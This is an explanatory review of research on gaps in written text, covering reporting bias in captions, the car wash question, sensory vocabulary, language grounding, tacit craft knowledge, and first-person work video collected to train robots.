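Omissions are easier to study in photo captions, because researchers can check the picture for what the writer left out. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the captions used to train models that handle both images and text. They argue from Grice's maxims that people will seldom mention where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, what happened before or after the picture, or what is absent from it. For example, someone who posts a photo of a crowd of 37 people might write "at the game today!" without mentioning the number.

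The researchers searched several caption collections for words that express these things, then read samples by hand to discard false matches such as "right of way". They also paid volunteers to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. The table gives the share of captions that contained each kind of information.

| Information | Captions from the web | Volunteers with general instructions | Volunteers who were asked for all four |
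|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 0.1% | 8% | 14% |
| Number | 1.7% | 23% | 39% |
| Absence | 0.1% | 2% | 52% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 2% | 44% |

The general instructions came from an older captioning project that told people not to describe the past or future, which may explain the 2% in the last row. Even so, the last column shows that people can easily write these things down when asked, though the request has to be specific. Instructions that asked for counts and positions produced more of both but almost nothing about before and after, and requiring longer captions only produced more of what people already tended to mention.

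Kamath and colleagues tested whether more data would make up for the gaps by evaluating 32 versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion image-caption pairs. Performance on spatial position and time order did not improve with scale. Negation improved very slightly. Counting improved more, but on the fitted trend, reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered three of the four scores, so the omissions don't seem to be specific to English speakers.

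The title is too strong as a statement about all models. In the same tests, Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model with only 7 billion parameters, scored 98% on positions, and OpenAI's o1, also from 2024, scored 97% on before and after. Both did worst on negation, where o1 scored 65% and people get nearly everything right. Their developers haven't published full details of the training data, so the good scores could come from targeted data, scale, or both. Kamath and colleagues showed that targeted data helps a little. Adding 26,000 examples, 39% of them involving counting, raised an open model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while adding the same number of ordinary examples raised it to 50.7%.

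They also found that captions written by GPT-4 leave out much the same things as human captions, and that some of the positions and counts GPT-4 did include were wrong. Using model text to make up for missing human text could therefore repeat the same omissions in the next corpus.

### Walking to the car wash

Nobody needs to write that a car has to be at the car wash for someone to wash it. In February 2026, a question that depends on this fact spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* found that 11 of the models answered correctly on a single try and only 5 did so ten times out of ten. People also get it wrong. Of about 10,000 who answered, 71.5% correctly chose driving.

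One possible explanation is that the models never learned the fact, because text so rarely states it. Another is that they learned it but didn't use it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked into this by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models. They compared each model's leaning towards walking to the car wash with its leaning towards walking to a coffee shop, where no car is necessary. The two curves had nearly the same shape:

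s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here d is the distance, s is the logarithm of the odds of "walk" over "drive", and δ is a roughly constant negative number. Needing the car made driving more likely at every distance. But none of the seven models had the flat curve that would result from treating the car as a requirement and favouring driving at any distance. Six of them favoured walking at short range and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

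Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions and had human raters check them. In one question of each pair, an unstated fact rules out the tempting answer, and in the other, a small edit removes that fact. For example, changing a couch to a lamp means the object is no longer too heavy to carry. They tested ten models, using versions available in July 2026.

When the hidden fact applied, the models chose the right action 80% to 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the raters. When it didn't apply, they still chose the cautious action 12% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for the raters. Most of the errors were therefore unnecessary caution, the opposite of the famous error of missing the hidden fact. DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions slightly better than the raters did. The models were still weak on questions in which an object has to be at the destination,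 answering 73% correctly when the fact applied. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving in only 46% of answers on average.

A harder test gives much lower scores. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that combine an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station, with many distracting numbers. They call the failure salience bias, because the details that stand out lead a model to start calculating and overlook what the task requires. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, rejected the plan in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, and the weakest model in 8.8%. They deliberately kept questions that a strong model had got wrong, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

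Wu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. For four models, they took the answers that had mentioned the problem but gone along with the plan anyway, and asked about the same facts without the original task. More than 90% of those answers became correct. This test is fairly easy, because the models had already mentioned the problem once. It also leaves out the answers that never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of the total for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 60% for DeepSeek-R1. Some of those could reflect real ignorance, though a model that can explain how an electric car works probably "knows" that the car can't run on petrol.

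The two studies differ on whether instructions help. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check first whether a task is feasible raised the scores of both models they tried it on. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the paired questions apart. The design of the tests may explain much of the difference. Every plan in the harder test is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks.

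Labs have released stronger models since these tests, and they may do better. The original question is also less useful now because it became famous. Many web pages now explain why one must bring the car, which people used to leave out because it was obvious. Li and colleagues warn that this may inflate scores. The question about tyres is a fairer test as long as it is not widely discussed online.

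### What a count of mentions cannot give

On this evidence, the worst case that Gordon and Van Durme raised in 2013 was too pessimistic about facts and rules. Models have learned the colours of ordinary objects and a good deal about what everyday tasks require, though they apply this knowledge unreliably. Frequencies are harder to learn from text, because the number of mentions is the number of events multiplied by the reporting rate, and text supplies only the product. For plane crashes, a government agency has published the number of events, and a model that has read the agency's tables can learn that flying is safe despite 603,933 mentions of crashes. But most of what happens in an ordinary afternoon has never been recorded in statistics, so counting words cannot separate the number of events from the reporting rate. The 610,040 mentions of hugs could mean that hugs are rare but often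 written about, or that they are so common that people seldom mention them.

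## Bodily sensation described in words

People write about bodily sensations, but their words may convey little of what they felt. Even a correct count of how often people hug would not show what a hug feels like. In *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, Levinson and Majid (2014) call the difficulty or impossibility of putting an experience into words "ineffability" and ask why it affects some senses more than others.

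An experience is weakly ineffable, in their terms, if a particular language currently has no way to express it, and strongly ineffable if no language does. By their test, a language can express a sensation only if it has an expression that is true exactly when the sensation is present. English has such an expression for blue, but Yélî Dnye, the language of Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, has no word for the colour. A speaker can say that something looks like shallow sea over sand, but the listener has to guess how shallow the sea is and whether the speaker means the colour or the texture.

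### Smells in English and in Jahai

English describes smells poorly. "Stinky" and "fragrant" express how much someone likes a smell, and "smells like a rose" names a source. Levinson and Majid suggest that English speakers find colours easiest to describe, then sounds, tastes and smells, and that textures are easier than pain. They base this ranking on intuition and on how much space a thesaurus gives each sense. But people do struggle to name smells. According to *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*, most people can correctly name only about half of everyday smells such as peanut butter and cinnamon. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (2026) cites a finding that children could name only 15% of hazardous smells but correctly identified 79%.

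The Jahai, nomadic hunter-gatherers of the Malay Peninsula, have words that refer only to smells. According to *Odor–color associations differ with verbal descriptors for odors*, *ltpɨt* describes the smell of flowers, perfumes and bearcats, and *plʔeŋ* describes the smell of blood, raw fish and raw meat. In experiments, Jahai speakers describe smells about as well as they describe colours. *Inter- and Intra-Species Communication of Emotion* reports that the Semaq Beri, who are also mobile hunter-gatherers, name smells more easily than the more settled Semelai, which suggests that way of life matters. Culture can enrich the vocabulary for other senses too. Levinson and Majid think European colour words owe a lot to the cloth trade, and mention that the Vatican has kept a set of 30,000 labelled colour chips for reproducing mosaics.

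Part of what English text leaves out about smell is weakly ineffable, and text in other languages could supply it, but second-hand accounts may not. *Does aroma influence Indigenous and local people's selection and utilization of plants?* reviewed 29 publications and found that only 12 studied the local words for smells and tastes. The others fitted what people said into Western categories such as "pleasant" or "strong".

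Pain is a harder case, because people can share a word only if they have some access to what it refers to. Two people can sniff the same fish, but nobody else can feel the backache the carer gets from lifting her father. Levinson and Majid think the best people can do is use a pain word for states in which they would feel or act similarly. Even for smells, a good vocabulary may not be enough. *The intentionality of smell* argues that someone who has named and classified a smell still can't say what it is like to smell it.

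### The octopus and the coconut

Language models raise a more general question, which is whether anyone could learn what words mean from text alone. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that this is impossible. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning links an expression to what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is about something outside language. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent. To understand e is to recover i.
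2. The training data of a pure language model contain expressions and nothing else.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to recover the intents.
4. A pure language model therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

"Climbing towards NLU" uses a story to illustrate what text leaves out. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. Small talk goes well, though the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut if it saw one. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can only send back something like "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages got that answer before. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some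 sticks, but the octopus has no useful advice.

The story has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. When Bender and Koller tried a version of the bear question on GPT-2, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. However, most of them have also learned from images and human ratings, and Bender and Koller accepted that extra data could teach a system meaning to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. The point about picking out a coconut is harder to dismiss because it concerns contact with the object rather than the quality of the reply.

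Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual role theory, the view that a word's meaning lies largely in how its concept relates to other concepts. They reject the idea that meaning depends on a link to objects. They point out that a country could issue postage stamps that were made of clear glass, too small to see or larger than a house. These would be stamps because people pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered, whatever they look like. They also think text contains evidence of the relations between concepts because human concepts produced the text, much as the moon's movements contain evidence of the gravity that produced them.

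They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they concede that the octopus lacks other parts, such as physical appearance. This concession matters little for stamps but more for the body. A model can learn from text that pressure makes a sore heel worse, that people wince when someone touches it, and that a red one needs attention. Whether soreness involves anything beyond such relations is an old dispute in the philosophy of mind that more text won't settle.

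Another reply is that speakers can borrow reference from their community. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the Andromeda galaxy, which people can talk about without having seen it, and cites Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that language models may inherit reference in much the same way. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), however, argues that models exploit the connection to the world that people have already put into text, without having that connection themselves. On either view, a model relies on someone having had the experience and written about it, so it would have less to borrow if little had been written. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language technology, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

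The dispute can confuse three separate claims: that models can predict what people report about sensations, that they can reason correctly about bodies, and that they have sensations. A model could predict how people rate the word "backache" without being able to work out which way of lifting causes one, and it could do both without feeling anything. Most experiments on this subject test whether models can predict reports. A few tests of everyday reasoning, such as Li and colleagues' question about a couch that is too heavy to carry, provide a little evidence about whether models can reason about bodies. None of this evidence shows whether a model feels anything.

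### How much of a flower is in the torso

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how models and people rate about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how good, exciting or easy to imagine something is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience something through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body. They might rate, for example, how much they experience "flower" by smelling or through actions of the torso. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, four times each.

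The researchers measured how well each model agreed with individual people and how well those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General qualities (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
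| Movement (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's correlation with the average human rating was 0.93 for how good or bad something is, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. The benchmark in the table is easier to meet than it looks, because one person's ratings are noisy. A model whose answers resemble the average can agree with individuals more than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did on good and bad. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger GPT models gave more human-like sensory ratings than smaller ones, but all of them still differed from people more than people differed from each other.

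GPT-4 didn't always do worst on the senses that are hard to describe in English. Its agreement fell short of human agreement by 1.11 standard deviations for hearing, but only 0.30 for smell and 0.11 for sensations inside the body. This may be because the scales measure how much a sense is involved, not what the sensation is like. Anyone who has read a few recipes could guess that soup involves smell, and a high rating for "headache" would not show how a headache feels. None of the 18 scales measures effort or fatigue.

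Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom describe their movements (reporting bias), or knowledge of movement may depend on having moved. More text would help only if the first explanation is right. These ratings can't separate the two, though the difference matters a great deal for practical skill.

Rating tasks also tell a model which sense to consider. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models instead had to generate properties of abstract concepts themselves. People given this task in earlier studies listed many bodily, social and emotional properties, and the models' answers differed from theirs by a large and consistent margin. Yet the researchers found some internal features related to sensation, inner states and social life in Google's Gemma models. Models may therefore encode more about the body than their answers show when the prompt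 doesn't ask about it.

### Octaves, tastes and trombones

Other experiments test judgments of how similar two sensations are. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave three GPT models written descriptions of pairs of stimuli, such as the computer codes for two colours, and asked them to rate the similarity from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three examples of real ratings. The researchers averaged ten answers per pair and compared the averages with human data.

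| What people had judged | Best model's correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch (25 tones) | 0.92 |
| Loudness (8 tones) | 0.89 |
| Colour (14 colours) | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants (16 recordings) | 0.57 |
| Taste (10 flavours, such as salt and quinine) | 0.54 |
| Timbre (12 instruments) | 0.42 |

The human data on pitch and consonants were new, so the models can't have memorized them. For both, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as one half of the human raters agreed with the other half. The models also rated tones exactly an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners tend to.

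The three highest correlations are for sensations that people can describe with numbers. A model could do fairly well on loudness just by comparing how close the figures are, and many music books explain octaves. Taste and timbre have no such scale, and the models did worst on them. The study didn't test touch, smell, pain or effort.

These high correlations are compatible with the poor ratings for movement, because similarity judgments depend only on how sensations relate to each other. If someone turned the colour wheel by a third, so that green took the place of red, the distance between any two colours would stay the same. A model with the turned wheel would get perfect similarity scores and still be wrong about which colour is red. But to rate how much an action involves the torso, a model has to place that action correctly on a particular scale.

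That can't be the whole explanation, because when Xu and colleagues also compared distances between words, the GPT models again matched people least well on movement. The more important reason is probably what people have written about. Far more people have explained the colour wheel than have explained which parts of the body we use to sit up in bed.

### What people born blind know about colour

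John Locke thought that a person born blind could learn that marigolds are yellow without really understanding colour. Later research suggests he underestimated how much people can learn from conversation and reading. The National Eye Institute (2021), a US research agency, describes a study in which people born blind knew, like sighted people, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and understood why.

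*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* describes a newer experiment in which Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours served the purpose of only one object. GPT-4 answered the same questions.

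Sighted individuals' estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.59 for blind individuals. GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individuals, whether sighted or blind. Blind people often reasoned from the maker's aims, such as using bright colours to hold a child's attention. This let them make good guesses about objects whose colours nobody had described to them. GPT-4 also gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them, though the experiment can't show whether it reasoned in the same way. When asked about the manual, it began its explanation with "Most I've seen". Hauptman and colleagues describe this version as text-only. If they are right, it had never seen a manual, and the phrase is a clear example of a model predicting what people say about an experience it hasn't had.

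Fine detail is harder to learn from language. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people born blind with two sighted groups. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that everyone in that study agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted* found that the differences between blind and sighted people were biggest for animals. Few people can learn a bear's size by touch, and writers seldom compare bears with cows.

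Blind people, however, have more to go on than the octopus, because they have bodies and four other senses and can ask someone what a word means. Their knowledge of colour shows that language can make up for much of one missing sense in a person who has the others, but it is weaker evidence about a system that has only text.

### What pictures add

Xu and colleagues found that the more closely a scale was tied to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 scales, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement on PaLM. The researchers attribute the pattern to training on images, which seems to have helped with touch as well as sight, perhaps because people can often see whether something is soft or rough. Taste had almost no connection with vision in the human ratings.

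Other results make this explanation less certain. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, so they attribute the advantage to better training on text. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Researchers also disagree about what GPT-4 was trained on. Hauptman and colleagues treat the June 2023 version as text-only, while Xu and colleagues, who collected their data in May and June of that year, count GPT-4 as a visual model. To avoid this problem, *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) used simple word vectors, which record only how words occur together in text, instead of a large language model.

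Images can supply some of what text omits, such as whether a bear is bigger than a cow. They help less with sensations that have no visible sign. A photograph of the father's heel would show that it is red, but his daughter has to touch it to find out whether it is warm, and only he can feel whether it hurts.

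## Manual work and practical skill

A mechanic who tightens a bolt by hand stops when it feels right. An apprentice who asks what "right" feels like may get the answer "you'll know". In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called this kind of ability "knowing how" and distinguished it from knowing that something is true. He argued that skill can't consist of consulting rules in one's head, because people can apply a rule well or badly, so applying it well would take another rule, and so on forever.

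Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) goes through his examples. Someone hammering a nail attends to the nail, and relies on the feeling of the hammer in their palm without attending to it. A pianist who starts attending to their fingers falters. Polanyi thought that when people can't specify a craft in detail, they pass it on by example, from master to apprentice. If so, a trade could leave gaps in the written record even if everyone in it wrote about their work online.

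(Some researchers use "tacit knowledge" in a different sense. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have it, meaning rules that nobody wrote into the system but that drive its behaviour. A model could have any number of these and still know little about bolts.)

### What a mechanic leaves unsaid

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays unsaid. The bolt can illustrate all of them.

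Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. The mechanics at one garage may know that a bolt on a certain van strips before it reaches the tightness given in the manual. They have only mentioned this in conversation, but it isn't a secret, and a single forum post would put it online.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as a mechanic's ability to feel a bolt begin to give and stop in time. A text can say "finger-tight, then a quarter turn", which helps a reader who has already tightened a few bolts by hand. A torque wrench, which measures twisting force, helps more, because the manual can then give a number and the reader no longer has to judge by feel. More text alone would add little. This kind of knowledge can also fade. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors routinely used AI for a few months and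 then found fewer growths during colonoscopies done without it. If skills fade like this more widely, fewer people will be left who could try to describe them.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. For example, how tight a bolt should be depends on whether it holds a brake or a garden gate, and on which of the manufacturer's warnings other mechanics take seriously. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that people acquire such judgment mainly by talking with others in the group. Text could supply part of it, since mechanics discuss such questions on forums, but a model would learn the standards of the mechanics who post.

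### The capacitor on the bench

Collins's best-known example of relational tacit knowledge comes from his 1970s study of physics laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a high-voltage device that fires in pulses. He found that none of them succeeded from written instructions alone.

In Collins and Thorne's retelling, the laser needed a heavy capacitor about the size of a car battery, connected by a lead to the top electrode. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. A long lead has a high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current. People who had spent time with a group whose laser worked tended to copy that group in mounting the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short, so the laser might work even if the builder had never thought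 about inductance.

A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are, so the instructions could be correct and still omit a distance that mattered. Physicists later explained why the distance mattered in terms of inductance, and anyone can now read that explanation. Collins and Thorne conclude that people can eventually write down any particular piece of relational knowledge, but that they keep creating more of it as they invent things.

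In physics, where careers depend on publishing, text may have the least about whatever is newest. A roofer has no such reason to write, so a trick that every roofer knows could go unwritten for decades.

### Why physicists ignored a paper

Collins and Thorne use another case from physics to argue that language models lack collective tacit knowledge. Collins had sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who argued that the standard type of detector was unsuitable. One granted, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper", but the physicists decided not to follow up on the paper.

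Most of their reasons are not listed in any textbook. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little in science, and the paper and its journal relied on a small circle of people who cited each other. The paper also read like a typical attack on relativity, a genre they considered long outdated. Collins added a reason of his own, that their training had taught them where to direct their attention.

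The physicists presumably did learn much of this from each other, but it is less clear that a model couldn't learn it from text. Software can look up an author's publications, and Collins and Thorne accept that a model might stumble on similar criteria in written sources. They object that a purely statistical filter would also rule out radical new ideas, whereas the physicists knew that they might be overlooking an unknown Einstein. But they offer this as an argument and don't report how any model judged the paper. Several of the physicists' reasons are also now available in text, because Collins published them.

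### Goats after the apocalypse

Models were tested on a puzzle called the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three boxes, where one contains a car and the other two each contain a goat. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car, from 1/3 to 2/3.

In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT recommended switching doors in the Monty Hall problem even if the doors were glass and the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne think the models picked up the answer from online discussion, or developers put it in by hand. So in April 2025 they invented a new version of the problem, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game.

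All 20 models Collins and Thorne tried gave the same answer, that the contestant should switch, and none of the answers included the possibility that a survivor might prefer a goat. The two researchers also collected 14 replies from people and discarded four as unsuitable. The other ten all included the possibility that a goat would now be worth more than a car, and one person added that it was "about context."

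The comparison favours the people somewhat. Two of the discarded replies were just "yes" and "no", and the people who gave them may well not have thought about goats. The researchers had also just explained the original puzzle to everyone, which could have made people wonder why the new one mentioned an apocalypse. Still, none out of 20 is striking. As with the car wash question, the models had probably learned the relevant facts but failed to use them.

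Collins and Thorne expect models to handle the new puzzle within a year or two, because people will have discussed it by then. This concedes much of the case, since if models can learn whatever people write down, relational tacit knowledge only delays them, and more writing would shorten the delay. The prediction is also a weak test, because a model would improve whether it had read the answer or become better at reasoning.

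As with the question about tyres, an unpublished variation is a better test. Collins tried one in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

Collins and Thorne also write that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that the written record doesn't discuss. A recent result in mathematics contradicts that claim. Chuma and colleagues describe a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, which came from work with the Fable AI model in July 2026 and wasn't in any existing text. Collins and Thorne do allow that machines can contribute to fields with fixed, agreed procedures, and anyone can verify this counterexample with a short calculation. Having an easy way to check an answer may matter more than having text about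 it. A mechanic can check a bolt with a torque wrench, but has no instrument for judging whether a customer's old gate is worth repairing.

### Carpenters in the subtitles

How much has been written about manual work is a separate question from how much of a skill writing can convey. Good counts of writing by manual workers are hard to find, but researchers have counted how often characters in films and television mention their jobs.

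Baruah, Somandepalli and Narayanan (2021), in *Representation of professions in entertainment media*, searched the English subtitles of about 136,000 titles from 1950 to 2017 for mentions of professions. After using software to remove false matches, such as "cobbler" meaning the dessert, they had 3.7 million mentions. Mentions of electricians, mechanics, carpenters, miners, farmers and tailors declined over the period. But so did mentions of 16 of the 23 occupational groups, including management and office work, so the trend isn't specific to manual trades. Only three groups were mentioned more: computing, science, and a broad group covering the arts, sport and media.

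Among mentions that expressed an opinion, Baruah and colleagues found more positive than negative ones for every occupational group. Four manual groups were among the ten with the lowest positive share, but these results are milder than the paper's description of sentiment towards manual jobs as generally negative.

Baruah and colleagues then compared job mentions with official employment figures for 1999 to 2017. In 14 of 22 groups, the frequency of mentions tended to rise and fall with the group's share of the workforce, which they take as support for the idea that media mirrors society. But this comparison doesn't show whether a group is mentioned in proportion to its size. Suppose that builders fell from 10% of workers to 8%, while their share of all job mentions fell from 1% to 0.8%. The correlation would be perfect, even though builders' share of mentions was only a tenth of their share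 of workers throughout. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of workers would reveal such a gap, but they don't report that ratio.

Even if a large share of scripted dialogue mentioned manual work, those mentions would be second-hand, because scriptwriters write the lines. They can also mention a trade without describing the skill, as when a character says "call an electrician" and nothing about wiring.

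### What how-to pages teach

Instructions for manual work, by contrast, are plentiful. Manufacturers publish repair manuals, tradespeople answer each other's questions on forums, and hobbyists write step-by-step guides. The corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted included about 7 billion tokens of tutorials, though many must be about cooking or software. Some quality filters remove handymen's pages unusually often, but a model may be able to learn the instructions for changing a brake pad from only a few surviving copies.

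Tests of physical common sense give some idea of what models learn from such text. Each question in PIQA, an English test from 2020, gives a practical goal and two possible methods, only one of which is correct. Developers were still reporting PIQA scores five years later. *Global PIQA* (2025) extends the idea to 141 language varieties, with questions by more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries. One part has 100 questions per language, written from scratch and often about local foods, objects or customs. The other has 103 four-option questions that depend less on culture, translated into 131 varieties.

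In results from 2026, some closed models averaged over 90% on both the translated and the local questions. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and labs have released stronger ones since. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 82.4% on the translated questions and 84.9% on the local ones. So models can learn a lot of practical knowledge without hands-on experience, at least in languages with plenty of text. Of the 146 teams that wrote questions, 29 drew on sources such as recipe blogs, DIY pages, question forums and how-to books, which shows that this kind of writing exists well beyond English.

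The averages hide some very low scores. The table gives the best result by any model for four African languages.

| Language | Translated questions (chance: 25%) | Local questions (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |

The models seem barely able to understand questions in Ekpeye and Idoma. They understand Lingala and Malagasy well but know less about local life, although the local questions may be harder in some languages than in others.

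Models were also poor at writing such questions. Two teams had a language model draft them and recorded how many were usable, which was only 14.6% and 22.0%. A high score shows only that a model can recognise a sensible method when it reads one. Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how still applies, since many people could pass a written test on welding and still weld badly.

### What the work is like

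Instructions are written for people who want to get a job done, so they seldom describe what the work means to someone who does it every day, such as whether she takes pride in a straight seam, which tasks she dreads, or what she would refuse to give up. A corpus could contain perfect directions for sewing an apron without including anything written by people who sew aprons for a living.

For value learning, the missing accounts of what manual work is like matter more than the directions for doing it. A system that has read only the directions could help someone sew an apron, but it would have to guess what a seamstress would want from a new machine or shift pattern. More repair manuals wouldn't fix that. Corpus audits don't measure the gap, because a plumber's post about soldering and another about what twenty years of kneeling did to his knees could easily get the same labels.

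### Cameras on the factory floor

Robot developers now collect examples of manual skill without relying on written accounts, by buying first-person video of people at work. The industry calls this egocentric data. A head camera records every working hour, including the hours of people who would never post anything.

*一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, and she sold herself to the robots"; Yi 易, 2026) describes a Chinese seamstress whose factory offered her an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear a camera while she sewed. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of such video in two years from up to 600,000 people. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the US startup Memories.ai says its network recorded over a million hours in one month.

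Robots do learn from the video. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes EgoScale, a project that trained a model for a robot hand on about 20,000 hours of human video. The average share of a task that the robot completed rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000, or nine to ten percentage points for each doubling. The project also used about 50 hours of human recordings matched to the robot's set-up and 4 hours from the robot itself, and the robot's hand was close to a human one in shape. Yi reports a similar gain for Nvidia's GR00T 2, whose average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% without first-person video to 70% with over 400,000 hours of it. In *HumanScale* (2026), pretraining on human video worked better than pretraining on the same amount of robot data, most clearly in unfamiliar situations. *HumanScale* calls its results preliminary, and the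 comparison stopped at 5,000 hours.

Robots can acquire some of what Collins calls somatic knowledge without anyone putting it into words. A skill that is hard to describe is hard to learn from text, but machines may still be able to learn it in other ways.

But video has gaps too. Zhang Li can feel whether the cloth is aligned and adjusts her pressure to suit, and Yi points out that a camera can't fully capture the force of her fingers or their contact with the fabric. Shao reports that developers ask for wrist cameras because a head camera can miss the moment when a hand touches an object. Force matters even in simple chores. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), an employee of Objectways, an Indian company that sells such footage, explains that a grip suited to a steel plate would smash a ceramic one. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a collection of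 videos of skilled work with instructions for each step, contains no robot actions, so developers have to combine it with robot data.

Buyers filter video too. A Chinese platform that Yi tried rejects footage if something blocks the lens, the movements are irregular or the task is incomplete. These rules remove bad recordings, but they could also remove footage of a seamstress fixing a crooked seam, which may be especially important for training robots.

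It isn't clear how much of this footage will reach general-purpose models. Memories.ai told Shao that its customers include three of the five leading AI labs, but wouldn't name them.

The workers' terms vary, and few look generous. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes an Indian housewife who earns just over two dollars for each hour of video of her chores. The platform that Yi tried pays 20 yuan per accepted hour, plus bonuses of up to 25 yuan for people who record enough in a day. Yi filmed about half an hour of chores such as wiping tables, but the platform accepted only a little over 20 minutes, which earned Yi less than 10 yuan. Renting the camera costs 19 to 39 yuan a day, so at the basic rate the first one or two accepted hours only cover the rental. Footage of this general type sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, though the sellers also pay for labelling,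 checking and rejected recordings.

Some workers aren't told what their recordings are for. The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back* reports that journalists spoke to 20 workers from two factories near Delhi whose employers had asked them to wear head cameras without telling them why. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* summarises a Guardian investigation, which found that factories were paid to take part and that many workers weren't fully informed about how the recordings would be used. According to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026), many fear surveillance and losing their jobs.

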